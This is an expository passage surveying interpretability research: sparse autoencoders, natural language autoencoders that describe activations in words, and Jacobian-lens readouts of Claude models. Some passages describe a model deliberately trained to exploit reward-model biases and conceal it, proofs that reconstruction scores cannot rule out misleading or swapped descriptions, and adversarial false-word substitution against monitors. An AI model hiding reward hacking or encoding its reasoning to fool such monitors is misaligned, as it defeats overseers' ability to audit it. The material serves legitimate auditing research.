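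*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gave SAEs a fairer test at detection by letting a probe combine up to 128 features. Across 113 datasets, it compared these probes with five kinds of ordinary probe on the raw activations. The SAE probes won on only 2.2% of datasets. They also gave no benefit on average when training data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, which is where a dictionary of meaningful features should help most. When the probes could use every token instead of just the last, the SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, but this fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use every token properly.

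One feature identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of those sentences, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it was inactive on the French phrase. An SAE can lower its squared error by learning a common English phrase, whether or not the feature matches the concept in other languages.

### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer an explanation for the weak steering. They distinguish *input features*, which respond to certain words in the text, from *output features*, which make the model produce certain words. For each feature, they multiply its direction by the unembedding matrix and list the 20 tokens with the highest scores. They then compute two numbers:

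- The **input score** is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are also on this list.
- The **output score** measures what happens when they amplify the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". It is the increase in the probability of the list's best-ranked token, with the probability weighted by that token's rank among all tokens.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 had an input score of 0.82 for "primary" and an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and moderate steering made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Few features scored high on both. Features with high input scores were common in the first half of the model and features with high output scores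 in the last third, while features in the layers between tended to score low on both.

Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1:

| Steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, high output scores only | 0.546 | 0.470 |
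| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Part of the reported two- to threefold improvement was present before filtering. Compared with the paper's own unfiltered run, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filter also drops concepts whose features steer badly, whereas the other methods had to handle every concept. The output score comes from an intervention, so the improvement comes from adding causal information that the reconstruction objective lacks.

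More recently, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled features by matching their activity to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". With the best-matching features and a separately tuned strength for each, SAE steering came close to LoRA on several sets of topics, though it stayed below prompting. They also filtered features by output score, but skipping this step made only a modest difference. This suggests that when topics are clear and labels are good, steering with a feature that detects a concept often does produce that concept. Prompting also improved with the simpler labels, so some of the gain comes from the concepts being easier.

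*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several steering methods and tasks and found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour were not the best set for steering it. Features whose directions resembled a probe's tended to steer about equally well. The paper connects this to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features, so picking the top few leaves out useful ones.

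### The case for reconstruction

AxBench and the probing study both supply the concept in advance. An SAE needs no labels and can reveal something nobody thought to test. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature active on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard grammar dataset labelled as correct. They had three language models vote on 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. In another dataset, a feature separated human text from AI text but mostly responded to punctuation, which led them to notice that the AI texts ended in a full stop more often.

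Kantamneni and colleagues later showed that an ordinary probe could have exposed both problems, so these discoveries don't prove that SAEs are necessary. But researchers found the problems with the SAE first, and reproducing a finding is easier than making it. The single grammar feature also did better on the mislabelled sentences than a probe trained on the faulty labels, perhaps because one feature has little capacity to fit the errors.

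Reconstruction also limits how much a code can have left out, which no collection of successful probes does. If a code has an FVE of F, the formula for FVE implies that it recovers at least

1 − (1 − F)/q

of the variance along any direction that holds a share q of the total. With an FVE of 0.95, a direction with 20% of the variance must be at least 75% recovered, and one with 7.5%, the average for the truth direction, at least a third. At 5% or below, the guarantee disappears. A part as small as the 6–7% that had most of the effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5's reports would be barely protected. What the code misses is still available as the vector x − x̂, and researchers can probe it, patch it or train another SAE on it.

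## Natural-language descriptions trained to rebuild activations

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation into a list of active features, and someone then has to work out what each feature means. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) instead encodes the activation as a paragraph of English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026 and applied it to three Claude models. One network describes an activation in words, and a second rebuilds the activation from those words. The description scores well if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. A good score shows that the words carry information about the activation, but it doesn't show that they are true, which much of the later research examines.

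### Training the two networks

Both networks start as copies of the model under study.

- The *verbalizer* is a complete copy. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the activation takes the place of one token's initial vector in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets of text.
- The *reconstructor* is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It processes the description inside another fixed prompt. A learned matrix and offset then convert its activation at the last token into the rebuilt vector.

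A plain copy of the model outputs nonsense when used as the verbalizer, because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a *warm start*. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize what a language model would be using at that point to predict the next words. They then trained the verbalizer to produce this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This gave an FVE of about 0.3–0.4.

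Reinforcement learning then takes over. For an activation h, scaled to length 1, the verbalizer samples a description z, and the reconstructor turns z into a vector ĥ(z). The reward is

−‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

which is zero for a perfect copy and negative otherwise. The verbalizer becomes more likely to write descriptions with high rewards, while the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions by ordinary regression.

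Text can receive this reward without being readable. In early runs without a warm start, some descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore also penalize the KL divergence between the verbalizer's next-token probabilities and those of its warm-started version. Šekrst and Geld point out that the warm start and this penalty, rather than the reconstruction error, keep the text in fluent English.

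The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8. Training and using them takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a long transcript is impractical.

### Hidden codes and false claims

Two networks trained together could develop a code that only they can decode. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote finished descriptions and measured the FVE again. Shuffling the snippets, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Compressing a description to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but compression also removes information.

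These tests would catch a code that depends on exact wording or order, but not one in which a false statement regularly stands for something else, because a good paraphrase keeps the false statement. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes that use false statements this way in an artificial setting where every text came from a template, so the true content of each activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction depended on some false wording. Changing that wording affected the reconstruction in 53–89% of cases with the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer, but in only 8–23% of cases with one trained separately.

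The descriptions that NLAs produce for real models also contain many false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to split descriptions of Opus 4.6 activations into separate claims and check each one against the text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and most false claims were related to the text.

When claims were deleted one at a time, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim hurt it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, so a claim's effect on the reconstruction is only weak evidence that the claim is true. Claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

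Dingeto tested individual claims more strictly by replacing each one with a false alternative. In descriptions from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a clear difference to the reconstruction. This is a lower bound, because a control test for a topic known to be encoded in the activation succeeded only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing whole descriptions did little harm to the reconstruction, while masking their content words ruined it. These results suggest that the reconstruction depends mostly on a description's gist and much less on its details.

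### What the descriptions get right

NLA descriptions contain many false details, but they can still lead researchers to facts they can check independently. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the answer well before the answer began, often before the prompt gave any plausible hint of it. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

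In another test, an AI agent had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Its developers had trained it to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause without access to the training data, whereas SAEs didn't reliably help. This shows that the NLA is useful for audits. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of this model, so its own weights also contained knowledge of the biases, and some of what it wrote may have come from them rather than from the activation.

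Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions change systematically with the activation. They combined activations, as in "king − man + woman", and used the verbalizer to describe the result. Across four open models, when the activations came from the words' own positions, 80–87% of the descriptions named the target word, here "queen", and almost none named the subtracted word. The verbalizer was not trained on combined vectors, so this is good evidence that it responds to the direction of its input.

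Descriptions can also help a model answer questions about a text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to estimate a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. They worded each question in 32 ways. For almost every wording, the model was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself.

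### Editing a description

None of these results shows that a model uses what the description mentions. For that, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the reconstructor to turn edited text into a steering vector. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and took the NLA's description of the activation at the line break. It mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt an activation from each version, and subtracted:

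edit direction = ĥ(edited description) − ĥ(original description)

They then added this direction to the model's activation at the line break. At high enough strengths, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

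"Rabbit" disappeared completely only when the added vector was at least half as long as the activation, which is a large edit. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse", with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The choice of layer may therefore explain some of the failures in Opus 4.6.

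In the rhyme experiment, the edited text contains the word "mouse", so the edit direction might just make the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a function that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation at the end of the function, and added the resulting direction at that token only. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than without the edit, and more often than with a random vector. Every answer was still a number.

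The edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number, so the result is harder to explain as the edit making a particular word more likely. But the behaviour was fragile. The share of even answers changed with the size of the reward in the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

### Identifying a state and describing its role

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced the method to the public as a way of turning Claude's thoughts into text. Šekrst and Geld argue that the training can't support such a strong reading. Their argument has four premises:

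1. A description explains an internal state only if the role it assigns to the state is the role the state really plays in producing the output.
2. The reconstruction score compares only two vectors, the original activation and the rebuilt one.
3. To rebuild the activation, a description has to pick out which state it is. It doesn't have to say what the state does.
4. Words about the state's role affect the score only by moving the rebuilt vector. False words that move it to the same place score as well as true ones.

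A high score is therefore no evidence that the description correctly identifies the activation's role. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second half, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score.

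Šekrst and Geld think the deletion experiment supports them, because false claims related to the text helped the reconstruction more than unrelated false claims did. One would expect this if the score measures closeness, whereas all false claims should count equally if it measured truth. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test claims about what a state does.

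The reconstruction score can't guarantee that a description gives a correct account of a state's role, but it doesn't follow that such accounts are usually wrong. For example, if the activation at a line break encodes a planned rhyme, a description that names the rhyme both identifies the activation and gives some information about its later effect. Experiments are needed to find out how often descriptions do both.

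In the editing experiments, changing a description's claims changed the model's behaviour, which seems to be a counterexample. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word simply picks out a different region of activation space, and the reconstructor produces a vector from that region. The steering that follows shows that the model uses this region, but the reconstruction score does not. They add that the reward experiment leaves open whether the edited state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards certain answers.

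The first part of the reply succeeds because a reconstruction score compares an activation with its rebuilt version and doesn't measure what the model does next, so the evidence about behaviour must come from the intervention. The second part is right about the published result, but a further experiment could narrow down the possible explanations. Suppose the prompt rewarded odd numbers and the user asked for an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" should produce more even answers if the edit changes how the model represents the reward, but not if it just pushes the model towards odd numbers in general.

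The reply doesn't mention another gap. The steering vector comes from the reconstructor, which can turn any text into a vector. Someone could write a sentence about penalties without consulting the verbalizer and might get an equally effective vector. The editing experiments therefore show that the reconstructor can translate text into changes that affect the model, but they are weaker evidence that the verbalizer correctly described the original activation. Making the same edit in text that the verbalizer didn't write would show how much its description contributed.

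Šekrst and Geld recommend checking a description by editing it. If changing a claim about a state's role leaves the reconstruction unchanged, researchers should mark the claim as unverified. If the reconstruction changes, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts. This is harder when nobody can observe the right answer, as when researchers ask whether a model suspects it is being tested.

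### Do false claims increase during training?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in the descriptions stayed roughly flat during training, while the quality of the writing got worse. If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, training should have made the descriptions more accurate.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. One language model judged whether each claim had support in the source text, and separately counted writing defects such as contradictions and unfinished sentences. They combined the two into an index:

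index = ½ × (share of unsupported claims now / share after the warm start) + ½ × (writing defects now / defects after the warm start)

The index correlated with FVE in all three models (0.78, 0.96 and 0.90). In one case, the source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text gave someone's real name, but it listed three wrong names.

The two studies disagree less than these correlations suggest. In the second half of training, writing defects were up by 0.71–1.00 per description, and the finished NLAs had 1.4–1.6 per description, so defects must have roughly doubled. The share of unsupported claims rose by no more than 11 percentage points, to about 80%. Most of the increase in the index therefore comes from worse writing, which the original study also found. Because FVE and the index both tend to rise during a training run, a high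 correlation between them doesn't show that better reconstruction causes more false claims.

The descriptions also became more informative. Lek and colleagues made pairs of similar texts with opposite answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They gave a judge model either the matching description or the other text's description, and measured the probability it assigned to the right answer in each case. After the warm start, this probability was typically 1.8 to 3 times as high with the matching description. Within a few hundred training steps, it was 3.3 to 11 times as high. So a description can become more useful for telling texts apart while more of its claims are false.

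Better reconstruction doesn't always make descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing followed several NLA designs for 500 training steps. Results on all their tests improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions got worse at revealing a book's period and at naming a plausible method behind the answer to a mathematics problem, possibly because such information does little to lower the squared error and the verbalizer replaces it with details that lower it more.

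They also tried rewarding true claims directly, using a judge model to check claims against the text. Using this reward for a final 50 steps of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but using it throughout training made them vague and full of hedges. The judge can only check claims about the text, so the reward gives no direct incentive to describe the model's own processing correctly.

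### What squared error leaves out

Even with a perfect reconstructor, the reward ignores some of what a description says. Lek and colleagues prove this by looking at all the activations that could have produced the same description z. Both the activation h and the rebuilt vector u have length 1, so

‖h − u‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖u‖² − 2h·u = 2 − 2h·u

The reconstructor has to choose one u for all of these activations. If their mean is μ, the average loss is 2 − 2μ·u. This is smallest when u points in the same direction as μ, and then μ·u equals the length of μ. The lowest achievable loss is therefore

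2 − 2‖μ‖

The best possible reward depends only on the mean of the possible activations. If a description rules out half of them but leaves the mean unchanged, the best possible reward stays the same.

Suppose an activation points right, left, up or down, each with probability ¼. Without a description, the mean is zero, so the lowest loss is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left still average to zero, so the lowest loss is still 2. The description "right or up" also rules out two directions, but the mean of the remaining two is (½, ½), with a length of about 0.71, so the lowest loss falls to about 0.59. Both descriptions provide one bit of information, but only the second improves the reward.

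*Flow-NLA*, the alternative that Lek and colleagues propose, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. The reconstructor must infer the noise, and from it the original activation. If the activation points right, the noisy copy might be about equally close to "right" and "up". The description "horizontal" rules out "up", so the estimate moves towards "right".

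The reward adds up the errors over many noise levels. When there is almost no noise, the copy reveals the activation and the description hardly matters. When there is almost nothing but noise, only the mean matters, as before. The levels in between reward descriptions for narrowing down the possibilities. "Horizontal" carries exactly one bit of information, and with ideal reconstructors it scores about one bit, or log 2, higher than a description with no information.

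| Model | Training | Correct classifications | Unsupported claims | Writing defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Squared error | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Squared error | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Squared error | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

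A judge classifies the source text using only the description. Flow-NLA kept these classifications about as accurate and reduced both false claims and writing defects, but most claims were still unsupported. The proof doesn't explain the improvement, because it concerns how much information a description carries, and a false phrase can still earn a reward under Flow-NLA if it helps predict the activation. Lek and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that other differences between their runs make it hard to attribute the improvement to the reward alone.

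### Why no reconstruction score is enough

A better reward could fix the problem with the mean, but Denamganaï (2026) proves a more general limit in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. In any NLA, all the verbalizer's text can be changed by a reversible rule, such as swapping "French" and "English" wherever they occur. If the reconstructor undoes the change before rebuilding the activation, it works from the original text, so every rebuilt vector stays the same, as does every score that depends only on those vectors.

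A human reader doesn't undo the swap, so they will think that French passages are English and English passages are French, even if the FVE is a perfect 1. The two NLAs have the same score but lead the reader to opposite conclusions, so no score of this kind can establish what a reader learns. Paraphrasing the descriptions wouldn't expose the swap either, because a faithful paraphrase would keep the wrong language.

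The proof concerns what the score can guarantee, not whether training will produce such swaps. Denamganaï notes that reconstruction and readability may still be correlated among NLAs trained in practice. The warm start and the KL penalty make a systematic swap of common words unlikely because both favour ordinary English, but a high FVE is not further evidence against such a swap.

An experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner (2026), which Denamganaï cites, shows how much depends on the warm start. They gave one NLA a warm start that taught it to produce implausible descriptions. Reinforcement learning for reconstruction then almost eliminated the difference in FVE between it and a normal NLA (0.68 compared with 0.70), but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

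Denamganaï also tested what readers learn from the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote a short true account and several versions with one or two details changed. A reader had to rank the true account above the others. The score is the reader's improvement over a reader with mismatched evidence, as a share of the maximum possible improvement, so 0% means the evidence didn't help and 100% means a perfect ranking.

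When the other accounts came from different conversations, readers of the Qwen activations or descriptions did well, scoring 58–74%. When the accounts differed only in details, a language model reading the descriptions scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92–100% when it read the conversation itself. A reconstructor from the other model's NLA did no worse than Qwen's own, so a private code doesn't explain the failure for Qwen. The descriptions identified the conversation but lost most of the detail needed to tell similar accounts of it apart. Readers also learned little about whether a hint had caused the model's answer.

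### Training the model in place of the reader

All of these remedies leave the model under study unchanged. In July 2026, Dingeto proposed training the model itself so that chosen information is easy to find in its activations. The method, RECAP, adds small linear classifiers to a middle layer. The model is trained both to predict the next token and to keep its activations in a form that lets the classifiers recover certain facts, such as which of 64 chosen words occurred recently in the text. Researchers then check the result with a new probe that was not used in training.

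In Pythia-160M, a small open model, new probes for these words had an AUROC of 0.97–0.99, compared with 0.77–0.80 in a model trained without the classifiers. Training with the classifiers did not measurably worsen next-token prediction. A new verbalizer also improved, but much less. Of the words it reported as being in the text, 44% were there, compared with 6% for the ordinary model. The NLA put only part of the information into words, even when it was plainly available in the activation.

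Dingeto therefore suggests using the probe to check the verbalizer's claims. In a test of this, an attacker replaced true words in descriptions with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible. Choosing the words this way removed about 87% of the drop in score that a false word would normally cause. The probe still distinguished true words from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95, while the same kind of probe on the ordinary model performed at chance.

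The protection covers only the information that someone chose in advance. RECAP gave the probe no advantage on other words. The benefit also fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the classifiers remain in place. The model may not use the information, either. When Dingeto patched the activations at the trained layer, the model's behaviour barely changed.

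## Verbalizable content: what an activation disposes the model to say

A natural language autoencoder gets its words from a separately trained reader, but the model under study can also put its own states into words. The model could often name a concept that its output never mentions. Suppose it completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it is part of an activation's verbalizable content if that activation would make the model say "spider" when asked which animal this was.

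For the model itself, *verbalizable content* is a disposition. A word is part of an activation's verbalizable content if the activation would lead the model to say it on a suitable occasion, whether or not that occasion arises. Salt is likewise soluble even when it is dry. In the coin model, coordinate 4 determines the answer to a question about s, so it makes s verbalizable even on runs where nobody asks.

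Being disposed to say a word is different from predicting it as the next word. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", the next token had to be "edly", but over a range of layers their readout ranked "orange" above every other token in the vocabulary. The readout ranked "edly" first only in the last few layers.

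### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Their readout is a lens. The simplest kind is the *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020. It treats a middle-layer activation h as if it were the model's last:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step, W is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The method assumes that middle layers use the same directions for words as the last layer. Because layers only add to the residual stream, the assumption roughly holds near the output, but less so in earlier layers.

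Gurnee and colleagues tried the lenses on a question whose answer was "red" and whose unspoken intermediate step was "Mars". They number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth. The logit lens found both words in the later layers, but below layer 58 it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

The *tuned lens*, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a correction for each layer, made up of a matrix and an offset trained to make the lens's probabilities match the model's final output. On the Mars question, this lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards and pushed "Mars" down the list. This happens because the training rewards any correct prediction, and an early activation may contain enough information to predict the answer before the model has computed it. In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came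 entirely from the offset, which is the same for every input.

### Deriving the Jacobian lens

The *Jacobian lens* (J-lens) measures what an activation causes instead of what it predicts. Suppose we add a small vector δ to the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The final-layer activation at the same position, or at a later position t′, changes by about

J(t, t′) · δ

where J(t, t′) is the *Jacobian*, a table of how fast each number in the final activation changes with each number in the earlier one. Multiplying the result by the unembedding matrix gives the approximate change in each word's score.

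On a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with the effects of how the current task uses the concept. In the question about legs, a push towards "spider" also raises the score of "8". Averaging over many contexts separates the two. Suppose the push raises the score of "spider" by 1 in each of ten contexts, and also raises the score of a different word by 3 in each, such as "8" in one and "silk" in another. The average effect is then 1 on "spider" but only 0.3 on each of the other words.

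Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each. This gives one matrix per layer:

J_ℓ = average of J(t, t′)

J-lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ · h))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, this is the logit lens. Each row of W · J_ℓ is the *J-lens vector* of one token. Moving the activation along that vector makes the model more likely, on average, to say the token now or later.

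The three lenses were compared on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens was best at finding the concept in all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was small in two. But through most of the model, it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. One would expect this pattern if finding unspoken concepts and predicting the next token are different tasks.

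### How the Jacobian differs from a regression

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, prove a theorem that seems to blur the contrast between causing and predicting. If activations follow a Gaussian distribution, and the later output y is a smooth function of the activation h, then

average Jacobian = Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear regression of y on h. Under these conditions, measuring effects and fitting correlations give the same matrix.

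Real activations aren't Gaussian, and Yan and colleagues derive a formula for the resulting gap. The theorem also treats y as a function of h alone, whereas in a transformer y depends on other token positions too. Suppose y = a·h + c, where c comes from other positions and tends to rise with h, so that c = b·h + noise. The Jacobian with respect to h is a, but regressing y on h gives a + b, even if everything is Gaussian. The regression coefficient therefore includes the contribution of other positions, which is one way a lens can anticipate results the model computes later.

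Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a related explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited. If a model is processing "basketball", a regression predicts whatever later layers usually add in such contexts. Slightly changing the activation towards "basketball" leaves that later processing almost unchanged, so the Jacobian mostly captures the concept itself.

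In practice, the J-lens mixes concepts with next-word predictions. Yan and colleagues tried to separate the two in the open model Qwen3-8B. They counted how many of the final layers already ranked the correct next token first, and the number of layer-position pairs where an intermediate concept appeared in the top ten.

| Effects included in the average | Layers with the right next token | Places where the concept appears |
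|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.7 |
| Only on later positions | 0.63 | 15.0 |
| Only on the same position | 1.00 | 17.1 |
| Strongest 20% of position pairs | 1.00 | 22.1 |

Dropping the same-position effects lowered both concept recovery scores, which suggests that concepts do not come only from effects on later positions. Keeping only the strongest effects improved both scores.

### The J-space

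A vocabulary has many more tokens than an activation has numbers, so some combination of J-lens vectors can usually produce any activation. Measuring how much of an activation a few of these vectors can produce is more informative. The *J-space* is the set of all sums of at most k J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights, where k is usually 25 or less. An activation's J-space component is the point in this set nearest to it, and the remainder is the activation minus that component.

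For example, suppose activations have two coordinates, the J-lens vector for "spider" is (1, 0), the one for "ant" is (0, 1), and k is 1. The nearest J-space point to (3, 1) is (3, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 1), the "ant" vector. A remainder can therefore still contain words that the J-lens can read, other than those chosen for the component.

In Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readouts become meaningful a little over a third of the way through the model. From there until shortly before the output, about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical position, but the J-space component never accounts for more than 10% of the activations' variance.

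### Swapping the word a model reports

To test whether this small component controls what the model says, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of 14 categories and then name it. When the category was sports, the J-lens ranked "Soccer" highly just before the model named it. They then measured how much of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors the activation contained and swapped the two amounts at every token position. With the amounts swapped, the model answered "Rugby".

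They also made these swaps with the two parts of a concept vector, its J-space component and the remainder, scaled to the same size. They built each concept vector without the J-lens, by taking the activation just before the model's reply to a prompt such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component used k = 16, and the items swapped in had not been among the model's ten most likely answers.

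| Vectors used in the swap | Share of the concept vector's variance | New item reaches the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | – | 88% |
| J-space component | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder | about 93% | 5% |

Later layers might still compute the concept from the remainder and write it into the J-space. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues clamped the relevant J-lens coordinates at their values from the unaltered run, and the remainder's success rate fell from 5% to zero.

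Scaling the edits to the same size favours the J-space component, because the remainder is almost four times as long in the original concept vector. The swap therefore compares the effects of equal amounts of each part, not how much each contributes to a normal report.

### Injected thoughts

A second test of reporting comes from Jack Lindsey's 2025 study of introspection in Claude models. Lindsey added a concept's vector to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Because the concept appears nowhere in the text, a correct answer must depend on the altered activations.

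In Gurnee and colleagues' version, the user's message says that someone may have implanted a thought. The researchers write the start of the model's reply, in which it claims to have detected one, and check which word comes next. Without an injection, the most likely word was "elephant", which the J-lens had already found at a comma in the user's message. When they added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to that message, the model reported "lightning". Across 100 concepts, the model named the injected one in most trials.

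The injection changed the output only where the model had to name the thought, as the dispositional definition requires. It didn't make the model say "lightning" earlier in its reply.

The J-space component of a concept vector produced correct reports nearly as often as a pure J-lens vector did. The rest of the concept vector rarely produced a correct report, even at several times the strength, so scaling alone does not explain its poor result in the swap experiment. Clamping the J-space coordinates removed nearly all of the little effect it had.

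The reports also depend on a small group of attention heads, the parts of an attention block that copy information between positions. Gurnee and colleagues picked the 1% of heads whose weights were best suited to passing on J-lens vectors. Switching them off cut the reporting rate from 54% to 9%, but switching off random heads in the same layers did not reduce it.

The researchers wrote the claim of detection themselves, so this version tests whether the model can name an injected concept, not whether it notices anything unusual.

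### Concepts used on the way to an answer

In the examples so far, the researchers swapped in the same word they hoped the model would output. In the question about the web-spinning animal, the two words differ. The J-lens finds "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

They repeated this on 50 two-step questions with intermediates chosen at random from the same category. The swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

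In a separate experiment with 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space is also special here. For each intermediate, such as China, they averaged activations from prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it. They then subtracted the average over all intermediates. The J-space component, now with k = 25, typically accounted for 10–15% of the resulting vector's variance.

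| Swapped | Answer changes to match |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates clamped | 6% |

The remainder is far more effective here than in the reporting experiments, but most of its effect disappears under clamping, so Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the remainder works mainly through the J-space.

The clamp may exaggerate this result because it keeps the old concept in the J-space as well as stopping the new one from entering. If the remainder now points to France while the J-space still points to China, later layers receive both signals, and a remainder that could change the answer on its own might fail to change it here. A cleaner test would set the J-space coordinates to their average over many countries, which would favour neither China nor France.

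### Is the link between words and causes built in?

The J-lens vector for "Rugby" is, by construction, a direction that tends to make the model say "Rugby", so we learn little from finding that adding it has this effect. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they expected some such relationship. This built-in relationship matters more in some experiments than in others.

Report swaps with pure J-lens vectors show that an average of tiny effects still works for a large edit. This is a useful check on the method, but it doesn't answer the objection because it isn't evidence of a special space.

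The experiments with split concept vectors partly answer it. Selecting the part of a vector that best matches J-lens vectors also selects for effects on words, so that part's effect on the report is unsurprising. The remainder, which holds the other 93% of the variance, had almost no effect on the report. This result is more informative, because the definition of the J-lens doesn't rule out an effect by a nonlinear route.

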